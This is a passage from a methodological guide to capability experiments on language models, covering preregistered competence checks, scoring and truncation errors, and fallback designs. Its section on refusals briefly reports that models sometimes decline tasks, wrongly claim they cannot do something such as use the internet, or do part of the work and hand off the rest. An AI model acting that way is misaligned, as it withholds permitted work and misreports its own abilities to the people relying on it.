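She can adapt a task from *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026). In its hardest problems, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2", the model must find C, then B, then A. After seeing three worked examples, the models solved the tasks with nearly 100% accuracy when they wrote out their reasoning. A decoder could read the value of A from Qwen2.5-7B's internal state about 18% of the time before the model started writing and 100% of the time later, which suggests that the model calculates as it writes.

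All the values in these problems are single digits, so an equation such as "A = 8 + B" already limits the answer to 8 or 9. The experimenter uses two-digit numbers instead, as in "A = 14 + B, B = 23 + C, C = 31 + 12", where the answer is 80. Her registration could read as follows:

1. The competence check uses 100 new problems, and the main experiment uses 200 others. The prompt format, temperature and output limit are the same in both. An answer that the program cannot parse counts as wrong.
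2. In separate conversations, the model finds C, then B when the prompt gives the value of C, then A when the prompt gives the value of B. It must answer at least 93 of 100 correctly at each step.
3. With chain of thought, the model must solve at least 80 of the 100 complete problems.
4. When the prompt leaves out the equation for C, the model must give the original answer to no more than 10 of the 100 problems.
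5. If the model scores below 93 at any step, we report which step failed and do not test the main hypothesis with this model.
6. If it passes every step but solves fewer than 80 complete problems, we report that it did not reliably combine the steps, and again do not test the main hypothesis.
7. If it gives more than 10 original answers without the equation for C, we replace the problems and repeat the whole check.

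The two thresholds are consistent, since three independent steps at 93% accuracy give an overall accuracy of 80%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% per step will pass all three step tests more than 99% of the time. At 95% per step, it will pass them only about 66% of the time, so the rule suits a study where rejecting a fairly good model is acceptable. The rule sets no minimum for answers without chain of thought, because the study measures the effect of removing written reasoning.

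A test of the overall score alone would pass some unsuitable models. For example, a model that gets two steps right 98% of the time and the third 85% of the time has an overall accuracy of about 82%. It would solve at least 80 of 100 complete problems about 70% of the time, but would pass the test of its weak step only about 1% of the time.

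## Telling inability from misunderstanding, format errors and truncated answers

A model can fail a competence check or a component check for reasons unrelated to the skill. The answer key may be wrong, the scoring program may miss a correct answer, or the model may run out of tokens before it reaches one. Before reporting that a model cannot do a task, an experimenter should read the transcripts of the responses marked wrong and rule out these causes in order.

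| Possible cause | What the transcripts look like | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable or wrongly keyed items | The model says there is no solution, or several strong models agree on the same "wrong" answer | Solve every item independently and run the solutions through the scorer |
| Parsing or format | The right answer is in the response, but the scorer missed it | Rescore the saved responses by hand |
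| Output limit | The response breaks off, often before any answer | Raise the limit until almost no response reaches it |
| Refusal | The model declines, does only part of the task or claims to lack a tool | Count non-answers separately and pose the same problem with harmless content |
| Misread instructions | The wrong answers follow a consistent rule | Score the answers against that rule |
| Extra demands of the test form | The model fails one form of the question but passes another | Ask easier questions in the same form, or test the same skill in a simpler form |

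The first check is whether the items can be solved, because an unsolvable item can look like a problem with the output limit. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash tasks on which guessing would score 50%, and in one condition left out a table that the model needed. Without the table, the model ran out of tokens on 78% of tasks at high reasoning effort and scored 9%. With reasoning switched off, it never ran out and scored 56%. An experimenter who saw only the truncated responses would have raised the limit, but the model would still have lacked the table.

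### Faulty items

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-debated paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. It used four puzzles of adjustable size: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

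In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that seats three. Some of Shojaee and colleagues' tests had this form, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero. In a revised version, they kept only the puzzles with five pairs or fewer, and replied that their finding stood because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

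Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with only solvable puzzles, ten times for each size. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. It had little trouble with two-seat boats, presumably including the three-pair puzzle that the earlier models had failed. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, though, and this puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings.

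A short program that searches for solutions would have found the impossible puzzles before any model was tested on them. If no program can solve the items, two people can answer them independently, and the experimenter can drop the items where their answers differ.

### Parsing and scoring

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) isolated the effect of answer extraction by scoring one saved set of Qwen3-8B responses to 1,319 school mathematics problems with three programs. The program that took the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.4%. The program that accepted only a number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%. The third looked for phrases such as "answer is" and gave 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up an intermediate result.

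An experimenter can detect such errors by reading a random sample of the responses that the program marked wrong. If she reads 50 and none contains a correct answer, she can be 95% confident that at most about 6% of all the responses marked wrong contain one. She should also read some that were marked right, since the program may have picked up the right number by accident. *MathConstruct* (2025) deals with format errors during the test by telling the model when a program cannot parse its answer and letting it try again. OpenAI's o1 corrected some of its solutions this way.

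Multiple-choice scores can also depend on how researchers read the model's answer. Some let the model write its answer, while others compare the probabilities it gives to the answer letters at one position in the text. In Verma's test of Qwen3-14B on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options, the model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answer. It scored 21.1%, below chance, when the answer was taken from the letter probabilities at the very start of the response, where this model did not reliably put its answer. The gap between the two methods was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B, so a method that works for one model may fail for another.

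Sion's graph task also relied on letter probabilities. Gemma's perfect score shows that this method can work, but the two Qwen models and OLMo might have scored higher if they had written their answers. Testing them that way on the same graphs would have shown whether the method lowered their scores.

### Output limits

Liu gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same 64 tasks under five output limits, at low and at high reasoning effort.

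| Output limit (tokens) | Accuracy, low effort | Accuracy, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 54.7% | 75.0% |
| 2,048 | 96.9% | 81.3% |
| 4,096 | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| 8,192 | 98.4% | 100% |

With a limit of 1,024 tokens and a competence threshold of 70%, the model would have failed at low effort and passed at high effort. Doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens put low effort ahead, with 11 tasks solved only at low effort and one solved only at high effort. Liu reports that every high-effort response that finished was correct, and that all the high-effort failures up to 4,096 tokens were truncated. He does not report the same for the low-effort failures, though the jump from 0% to 96.9% makes truncation the likely cause of most of them.

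Truncation is easy to count, because the software that runs a model usually records why each response ended. In Verma's results, 59% of Qwen3-8B's responses to the mathematics problems reached a limit of 256 tokens, and accuracy was 51.6%. Only 41% finished, so at least one response in ten reached the limit and still scored as correct, presumably because the model had already given its answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% of responses reached the limit, and accuracy was 93.2%.

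A high token limit adds little to the average length of responses, since most end on their own. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average response grew by 1% and only seven of the 1,319 answers changed. He advises researchers to use separate items to set the limit for each combination of model, task and prompt format, raising it until truncation is rare and accuracy stops improving.

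Reasoning models need higher token limits than other models. According to *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning used about 6,066 tokens per answer and scored 72.2%, but scored 53.5% when limited to 1,024 tokens. The ordinary Phi-4 scored 78.9% with about 379 tokens per answer. If both models were limited to 1,024 tokens, much of the difference between their scores would come from the limit.

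If accuracy stays low as the token limit rises, something other than truncation is the cause. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), GPT-5 needed a minimum number of tokens to work out short programs in their standard form, but a higher limit did not solve the problem when the programs were written in a form that goes against the usual expectations.

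### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Researchers also disagreed about whether output limits explained another of Apple's results. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and a stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. Their accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. Near that size they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

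Lawsen, who credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the failures reflected limits on answer length. He cited a transcript in which a model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". In the first version of his comment, he assumed that models rewrote the full list of moves at every step, which would have filled the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks. After readers objected, he assumed a single list with ten tokens per move. By that estimate, eight disks take about 2,550 tokens and 12 disks still fit within the limit. Lawsen acknowledged that accuracy collapsed well before answers would have reached the limit, and suggested that the models were stopping before they had to.

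Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. This is good evidence against truncation, because a truncated list would be correct up to the point where it stops. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to check whether random sampling was causing the errors, and its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier than before.

It is less clear what the models were unable to do. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 255 moves without a mistake only about 8% of the time, even if it understands the puzzle perfectly. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one does not test reasoning.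 The two findings are compatible, since the models could reproduce the method but could not reliably carry out hundreds of steps. Researchers should report which of these abilities they tested.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the need for a long answer by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with each prompt starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length cannot be the whole explanation. Errors could still accumulate, since every move had to be right. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks on and often moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule. All these results come from models available in 2025 and are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

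### Refusals

METR (formerly ARC Evals), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published guidelines in 2024 for elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance. The guidelines describe several kinds of refusal. A model may decline on ethical grounds, wrongly claim that it can't do something, such as use the internet, or do part of the task and suggest that someone else finish it.

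If a model refuses to solve a problem, the experimenter can check whether it has the ability by giving it a problem with the same structure but different content. For example, if the model won't calculate the dose of a poison, she can ask it to calculate the amount of fertiliser for a field, using the same numbers.

Refusals and other non-answers can push a score below chance. In one of Liu's tests, the model had to choose between two courses of action that fitted the description equally well, so withholding an answer was reasonable. It scored 50% with reasoning off, 19% at low effort and 9% at high effort, because with reasoning it often gave no decision. A low score on a two-option task can therefore mean a bias toward the wrong answer or a large number of non-answers, and the experimenter needs to count wrong answers and non-answers separately to tell which.

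A refusal should still count against the model in a competence check, because the model would probably refuse similar items in the main experiment. But researchers should report that the model refused, not that it was unable to do the task.

### Misread instructions

In the 2-back task from *CogBattery*, the model judges whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. In the series K, T, K, K, the third letter matches and the fourth does not. A model that answers "no match" for the third letter and "match" for the fourth is correctly comparing each letter with the one just before it, which is the wrong task.

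Earlier researchers found that GPT-3.5 did worse on n-back tasks as the distance between the letters being compared grew, and attributed this to a human-like limit on working memory. In 2024, Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis tested a range of open models and concluded that poor scores came at least partly from failing to understand the task or to keep following its rules. An experimenter can check for this by scoring the same answers against rival rules, such as matching one letter back. If a rival rule fits much better than the intended one, the score doesn't measure memory.

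Sometimes the instructions cause the failure. Lawsen notes that the Blocks World prompt in the Apple study asked for the shortest series of moves, but the scorer accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the prompt was therefore attempting a much harder problem than the one the researchers were scoring. The revised Apple paper prints the prompt without the requirement to find the shortest series.

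The problem is worse with base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, argue that researchers cannot assume such a model is trying to answer correctly. A base model may continue a question with a wrong answer because some textbooks print one and then explain the mistake. Many studies of models' internal workings use only base models. The objection also applies to GPT-2, which Han and colleagues used as an example of a model that cannot reason. Its chance-level scores are consistent with inability but do not establish it.

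Worked examples often make a task clearer, but their order can affect accuracy. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. An experimenter who adds examples should try several orders on pilot items and then register one.

### Extra demands of the test form

A test can require skills other than the one under study. To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a model must understand the question as well as the grammar. A researcher can remove the need to understand the question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared more and less demanding tests of the same abilities. Models did worse on the more demanding tests, and the gap was larger for models with fewer parameters and less training data.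 Comparing small and large models on a demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference in their underlying ability.

Verma's results with letter probabilities show that the simpler form isn't always the better measure. It can also test something different, as when Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves. The competence check should use the same form as the main experiment. If the model fails, the simpler form can then help find out why.

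Another approach keeps the form and makes the question easier. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a problem they call "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model is asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They wrote four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt type. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another.

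They then kept the description of the family and changed the question. "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" requires understanding family relations but no arithmetic. "How many siblings does Alice have?" requires adding the two numbers. "How many girls are there in total?" requires counting Alice among the girls, and has the same answer as the original problem. The models solved all of these reliably, so difficulties with reading the numbers, basic family relations, simple addition or the answer format cannot explain the failures.

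The pattern was also the same whether the prompt asked for a formatted answer, encouraged careful thinking or allowed only the final number. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise the same structure when the numbers change. The controls fit this conclusion, but they test the parts of the problem more than their combination, so the results would look similar if the models had difficulty combining the parts. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on average, but their accuracy also varied widely between versions of the problem.

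A control question is most informative if it has the same opening, answer format and, where possible, correct answer as the main question, and differs only in the operation that the experimenter suspects is causing the failure. The experimenter should report the results for each version separately, since an average would hide a pattern like GPT-4's.

### Repairs before and after registration

METR's guidelines divide failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures, such as refusals, crashes and simple formatting mistakes, have little to do with ability, and a fix that works on one set of tasks should work on nearly all others. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. "Tradeoffs" are easy to fix for one task, but the fix may harm performance on another. For example, a model that checks every step may do better on a short task but run out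 of tokens on a long one.

Under these guidelines, evaluators may work on all three kinds of failure with a development set. On the final test set, they may repair spurious failures by rerunning the task, correcting the problem by hand or counting the attempt as a success. They may do the same for tradeoffs if they decided to beforehand, but they must not correct real failures. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

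METR wanted to estimate what a model might do after moderate further work, because underestimating a dangerous ability is a more serious mistake than overestimating it. A capability experiment has a different aim, and if the experimenter counts refusals as successes, the model may pass the competence check and then refuse the same kind of item in the main experiment. She can use METR's categories to explain failures, but the competence score should include only answers the model actually gave.

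On pilot items she can make any repair, such as replacing faulty problems, rewriting the prompt, correcting the parser or raising the output limit. Once she has registered the study, the effect of a repair depends on what it changes:

- **Running the registered procedure correctly.** If the server crashes or the code does not do what the plan says, she can fix the fault and rerun the affected items under the registered retry rule. She discloses the correction, but the analysis remains confirmatory.
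- **Removing faulty items.** She can remove an item that is provably unsolvable or wrongly keyed, provided that she examines all the items and not only those the model got wrong. She removes it for every model and condition and reports the score with and without it.
- **Changing the scoring rule.** Saved responses make rescoring easy, but the new rule comes from someone who has seen them. She reports the registered score as the result of the check and the new score as exploratory.
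- **Changing what the model receives or how much it can write.** A new prompt, new examples or a higher output limit creates a different test. The original failure stands, and the revised version needs a new registration and new items.

She can avoid some of these problems by preregistering a repair. For the output limit, she could write: "If more than 2% of responses reach the limit, we double it and repeat the whole check on new items, up to 16,384 tokens. We use the final limit in the main experiment and report every attempt." The rule depends on the share of truncated responses, not on accuracy, so she can't use it to keep trying until the model passes.

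Repeating the whole check is better than rerunning only the truncated responses, which Liu did for 95 responses in an earlier part of his study. A partial rerun gives the model a second chance on items where its first response was too long but not on items where it finished with a wrong answer. The resulting score mixes results from two output limits and may not match the model's accuracy under either.

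## What to do when accuracy is too low

If the model still scores close to chance after the experimenter has ruled out faulty items, parsing errors and truncated answers, she can stop, or she can change the items, the model or the measure. Each change affects what she can conclude, so she should specify in the preregistration which changes she may make and in what order.

| Response | What it costs | What she can still claim |
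|---|---|---|
| Stop | The work done so far | The model missed the threshold, and the hypothesis remains untested |
| Add items | More runs, sometimes thousands | The original claim, if the larger sample meets the threshold |
| Use an easier level | New items, another check and a risk of ceiling effects | A result for the easier level only |
| Screen another model | Another check for each model | A result for the model that passed, alongside a list of those that failed |
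| Use a finer measure | Access to probabilities, or a scheme for scoring partial answers | An effect on that measure, which may never change an answer |

If the registration names no alternative, the default is to stop, as Sion did with Qwen3-4B. Stopping is also the only response that cannot introduce a new error.

Adding items helps if the first check was too small to show whether the model can do the task. Suppose a model passes by getting at least 12 of 16 two-option items right, and a model that fails gets 16 more items and passes if it has at least 23 of all 32 right. This extension raises the pass rate from 80% to 93% for a model with a true accuracy of 80%, but only from 3.8% to 4.3% for a model that guesses. It is worthwhile, provided that the experimenter preregisters it, allows it only once and counts all 32 items. If she instead discarded the first 16 items and started again,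 a guessing model would pass 7.5% of the time.

She could also keep a weak model and enlarge the main experiment. On a two-option task, a model with 55% accuracy solves a tenth of the items and guesses the rest. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the loss of half that ability takes about 6,240 items per condition, and the result would apply only to the few items the model can solve. A larger experiment doesn't help if the model can't solve any of the items.

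Making the problems easier usually costs less. If the model fails three-step problems, the experimenter can use two-step problems, as long as they still require whatever she is studying. Choosing the level by base accuracy does not bias the comparison, because base accuracy is measured only in the plain condition. The main experiment still needs new items, however.

The hypothesis should determine the order in which an experimenter tries these responses. She should add items first, because that leaves the claim unchanged. After that, if her hypothesis is about a particular model, she should try easier levels before giving up on the model. If it is about a particular task, she should keep the task and try another model.

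### Trying models until one passes

Screening several models, like trying several prompts, raises the chance that at least one check is passed by guessing. If three models are only guessing and each has about a 4% chance of passing the 16-item check, the chance that at least one passes is about 11%. Testing each model at two levels of difficulty makes six checks, and the chance rises to about 21%.

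Models that can do a little of the task are a bigger problem. A model with a true accuracy of 60% passes this check 17% of the time, and at least one of three such models passes 42% of the time. The best score of the three will average about 70%, so an experimenter who picks the highest scorer will typically believe she has found a model at the threshold when all three are well below it.

A second check on fresh items removes most of this error. If the model that passes must also get 42 of 60 new items right, the chance that one of the three 60% models is accepted falls from 42% to between 3% and 4%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% still passes both checks 78% of the time. Sion's retest of Gemma on new graphs was a check of this kind.

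The registration should also fix the list of models, their order and the maximum number. For models that do not exist yet, Thomas and colleagues suggest adding a limit on the price per token and a rule for model families that appear later. The same precision is useful with existing models, because writing "the next model on this list" instead of "a stronger open-weight model" removes the experimenter's freedom to choose.

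The researcher must finish screening all the models before she runs the main experiment on any of them. If she applies the threshold after running everything, she'll know which exclusions help her hypothesis.

### What finer measures can show

Accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong, which can hide progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the situation with a hidden score *Z* that varies continuously and a threshold *τ*. Accuracy is the probability that the score exceeds the threshold:

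*A* = P(*Z* > *τ*)

Suppose a model answers an item correctly when a hidden score exceeds a threshold, and the score is normally distributed across items. If the average score rises one standard deviation at a time, from three below the threshold up to the threshold, accuracy goes from 0.1% to 2.3%, then 16%, then 50%. On a 50-item test, models at the first two levels would typically get no items or one item right, so they would look equally incapable even though the second is closer to solving the task.

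When accuracy is too low to show a difference, the log odds of the right answer can still reveal it. The log odds are the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option divided by the probability it gives to the wrong one. Zero means that the model favours neither. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, recorded log odds alongside the chosen answers in a preregistered study of whether models take "some boys play" to mean that not all of them do. They also cut the models' reasoning short at various points and forced an answer. To check this method, they compared answers forced before any reasoning with answers from the ordinary setting without reasoning. Qwen3-8B chose the "not all" reading 35.8% of the time when forced and 38.8% in the ordinary setting, so the two methods roughly agreed. An experimenter who uses a finer measure than accuracy needs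 a similar check, preferably on easy items where accuracy is also informative.

Some finer measures can improve even when the model has learned nothing about the answers. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that always gives "A" a probability of 100% on a balanced four-option test has an average Brier score of 1.5. If the model only becomes less confident and spreads its probability evenly across the options, the score halves to 0.75, but accuracy and the average probability of the right answer both stay at 25%.

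Researchers have debated measures of this kind in work on "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, in which models performed at chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of measure had produced many of these jumps, and that the same models improved smoothly on continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they claimed only that continuous measures make progress look more predictable, not that such measures are better.

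Later work does not settle the question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval, saved versions of the models started to improve markedly only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. This held for accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. In contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, using 1,186 models on six of them and 4,569 models on six harder ones. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in continuous measures such as word length and vocabulary, but these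 describe the form of a model's text more than its ability to do a task.

The results of Du and colleagues matter most to an experimenter whose model is at floor, because they show that a finer measure can be at floor too. She should confirm that the model scores above chance on the finer measure before using it to test an intervention.

Even a clear effect on a finer measure than accuracy supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose deleting the reasoning lowers the probability of the right option from 12% to 8%, while the model gives another option 60%. The reasoning carried some information about the answer, but the model was wrong both with and without it. The experimenter therefore can't conclude that the model uses its reasoning to solve such problems.

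### One right answer in 1,000 attempts

An informal trial posted on an online forum tested whether GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, could multiply 382 by 4,837 without writing out the steps. One prompt told the model to write about elephants' trunks and then give the answer. It gave the right answer, 1,847,734, in 10 of 1,000 attempts. It was never right in 1,000 attempts with each of two other prompts, which required an immediate answer. The experimenter inferred that the model was calculating while it wrote about elephants.

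Someone then pointed out that the elephant prompt was about twice as long as the others, and that the extra length alone might have helped. The experimenter wrote an immediate-answer prompt of nearly the same length. With it, GPT-4o was right once in the first 1,000 attempts and never in the next 5,000.

A model with no successes in *n* attempts may still have a success rate above zero. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*, which is 0.06% for 5,000 attempts. The second run is the better guide to the rate because the surprising success in the first run was the reason for doing the second. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a run of 5,000 attempts would produce no right answers only about 0.7% of the time.

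The one correct answer is weak evidence that the model can multiply. A model can estimate that the product is about 1.84 million, and it can find the last digit from 2 × 7 = 14. A random guess at the remaining three digits would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average. Counting correct digits would show this partial knowledge, but it would not show that the model could complete the calculation.

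GPT-4o succeeded 10 times in 1,000 attempts with the elephant prompt and once in 6,000 with the prompt of similar length, a difference that is harder to attribute to luck. But every attempt used the same multiplication, and the prompts also differed in wording, so the trial supports only the claim that GPT-4o reached this product more often with the elephant prompt. To find out whether writing about something else helps a model calculate, the experimenter should have used many smaller multiplications, including some that GPT-4o could already answer immediately.

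Very low accuracy may reflect how researchers trained the model more than what this kind of network can do. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a model trained on multiplication with written steps that the researchers gradually removed. It learned to compute products of pairs of digits in its early layers and retrieve them in later ones. A model trained in the standard way did not develop this structure.

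Newer models also do better on multiplication in general. In the June 2026 update of the informal test *LLM Mental Math* (2025), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all 35 problems correctly. However, the test includes reasoning models, so a correct answer may not have come from hidden calculation. In the May 2025 version, no model was marked correct on the hardest problem, but the answer key was wrong because the program had rounded the product. This error may explain at least part of the apparent floor.

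### Eleven models and ten rules

*Numberwang*, a pilot from January 2025, tested whether language models could discover a hidden rule by experiment, as in the psychologist Peter Wason's study of people. Each model saw three lists of integers that obeyed a rule, such as "the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers". It could then propose five new lists per round, for up to 19 rounds, and learn which obeyed the rule. The code repository, eggsyntax's *numberwang-pilot* (2024), refers readers to a preregistration document.

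The researchers tested 11 models on the same ten rules, with one conversation per rule. Four models found none of the rules and five found one. OpenAI's o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four. Overall, the models succeeded in 12 of 110 conversations, or 11%.

In about a quarter of conversations, mostly with smaller models, the model failed to produce valid JSON, the data format the program needed. Format errors alone can't explain the low scores, because dropping all those conversations would have raised the success rate only to about 15%.

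The experiment measured the ability itself, so low scores were a legitimate result. But with only ten rules, the scores are very imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28% for a model that found no rules, from 2% to 40% for one rule, and from 17% to 69% for four. The data are not enough to rank the nine weakest models. They are also a poor basis for studying which strategies lead a model to the right rule, because most models succeeded at most once.

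Sonnet's leading score also has weaknesses. Sonnet found five rules at first, but the researchers had accidentally left out two of the three example lists for two of the rules. When they reran those two rules for every model, Sonnet's score fell to four. In two further reruns of the experiment, it found three. The researchers had also spent about seven hours refining the prompt, largely with Sonnet, and used Sonnet to judge whether each proposed rule was correct. They disclose all of this and suspect that the score of four is an outlier.

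Partial credit for wrong answers that are close needs its own chance level, because guessing can earn some of it. For the rule that the number of elements must be prime, o1-preview answered that a list must contain at least two integers. It had tested no list of four or more elements, so it never saw a counterexample. A scorer could apply the model's rule to fresh lists and count how many the rule classifies correctly. On ten lists of integers, one of each length from one to ten, o1-preview's rule is right for five. A model that had learned nothing and accepted every list would be right for four, so most of the credit here would come from guessing.

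Easier rules would have been a better fallback. The researchers had chosen the ten rules from a pool of 60 to cover a range of difficulty, and their estimates of difficulty were mostly right, so they could have registered a larger set of easy rules for any follow-up question about strategy. Instead, they planned a larger project with randomly generated toy worlds, where invented objects have invented properties. Such worlds guard against memorised answers but don't make the task easier. According to a short summary in *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the models in that project could do scientific research, though unreliably.

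### A floor in a biology laboratory

Low success rates can also spoil an experiment on people who use language models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with both the internet and language models. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The primary outcome was completing all three tasks in the core sequence (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

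Hong and colleagues registered this outcome on AsPredicted before the participants started. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the study had begun, but before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used language models. The primary comparison is therefore confirmatory. In the language-model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not significant (p = 0.759).

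Hong and colleagues had expected rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, and had chosen the sample size to give 90% power for that difference. With a base rate of 6.6%, detecting even a doubling of that rate with 80% power would have taken about 320 people per group, by the earlier formula. They calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against the large effect they had expected, but provides little evidence about smaller ones.

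As a fallback, the study had registered a milestone for each task, such as keeping cells alive through one round of growth instead of three. People with language models reached the milestone more often in every task except virus production. But the milestones came late in each task, so they could not distinguish someone who had made good progress from someone who had barely started. A registered partial outcome should include at least one early step that most participants, or most models, are likely to reach.

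The remaining analyses were post hoc or exploratory. A Bayesian model that combined all five tasks estimated that language models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Another analysis broke four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. Both results suggest a modest benefit, but they depend on assumptions that the registered comparison did not need. For the core sequence, the observed success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the Bayesian model estimated a factor of 1.32. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so better results on other tasks raised its estimate for the core sequence.

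Hong and colleagues also changed some criteria after the study began. On the second day, after few participants had passed a preliminary test of measuring small volumes of liquid, they added a lower standard that allowed participants to move on. After the study, they cut the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little of one material to reach it. They did this while still blinded, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one group.

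Experimenters who work with language models can take the same precaution by writing the program to report only base accuracy in the plain condition until they have fixed the level, the model and the threshold.

### Replacing a measure after the fact

When a registered outcome shows no effect, the experimenter can nearly always find another measure that looks better. She might try log odds, partial credit, milestones, response length or a subset of the items. With five independent measures and no real effect, at least one will be significant at the 5% level about 23% of the time. That chance is lower when the measures are correlated, but she can try far more than five.

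A researcher must not replace a registered measure after seeing its result. If accuracy was the registered outcome, she reports it first, even if it is at floor, and labels any finer-grained measure exploratory. Hong and colleagues followed this order in their abstract, where they report the null result before the combined analysis and call the combined analysis post hoc.

A finer measure than accuracy can be a confirmatory fallback if the researcher preregisters what it is, how to calculate it and when to use it. The condition for using it must depend on base accuracy, for example "if accuracy in the plain condition is below 60%, the main outcome is the log odds of the right option". With a condition such as "if accuracy shows no effect", the researcher would be testing the hypothesis twice and would have to correct for two tests.

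### A fallback clause

For the experiment on deleted reasoning, suppose the experimenter has three-step and two-step versions of her two-option problems and plans 200 items per condition, which calls for a base accuracy of 76%. Her registration could say:

1. We screen models A, B and C in that order. Each model starts with three-step problems and moves to two-step problems if it fails. We test no other models or levels.
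2. Each check uses 60 new items in the plain condition. A model passes with at least 46 correct answers.
3. If a model gets 40 to 45 right, we add 60 new items once. It then passes with at least 92 correct out of 120.
4. A model that passes takes a confirmation check on 60 other new items at the same level and must again get at least 46 right. If it does not, we count the level as failed and continue.
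5. We run the main experiment once, on new items, with the first model and level to pass confirmation. Our conclusions apply to that model at that level.
6. We report the average log odds of the right option for every check as an exploratory measure. It cannot turn a failure into a pass or replace accuracy as the main outcome.
7. If no model passes, we stop and report that we did not test the hypothesis. In every case, we list all the models, levels and scores.

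Under this clause, a model with a true accuracy of 85% on three-step problems will pass both checks at that level about 97% of the time. If all three models have a true accuracy of only 70% at both levels, one of them will pass about 16% of the time. Without the confirmation check, one would pass about 70% of the time. An experimenter with a hypothesis about one model would delete B and C from the clause, and one with a hypothesis about three-step problems would delete the easier level.

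## Other ways to show that a task is within a model's ability

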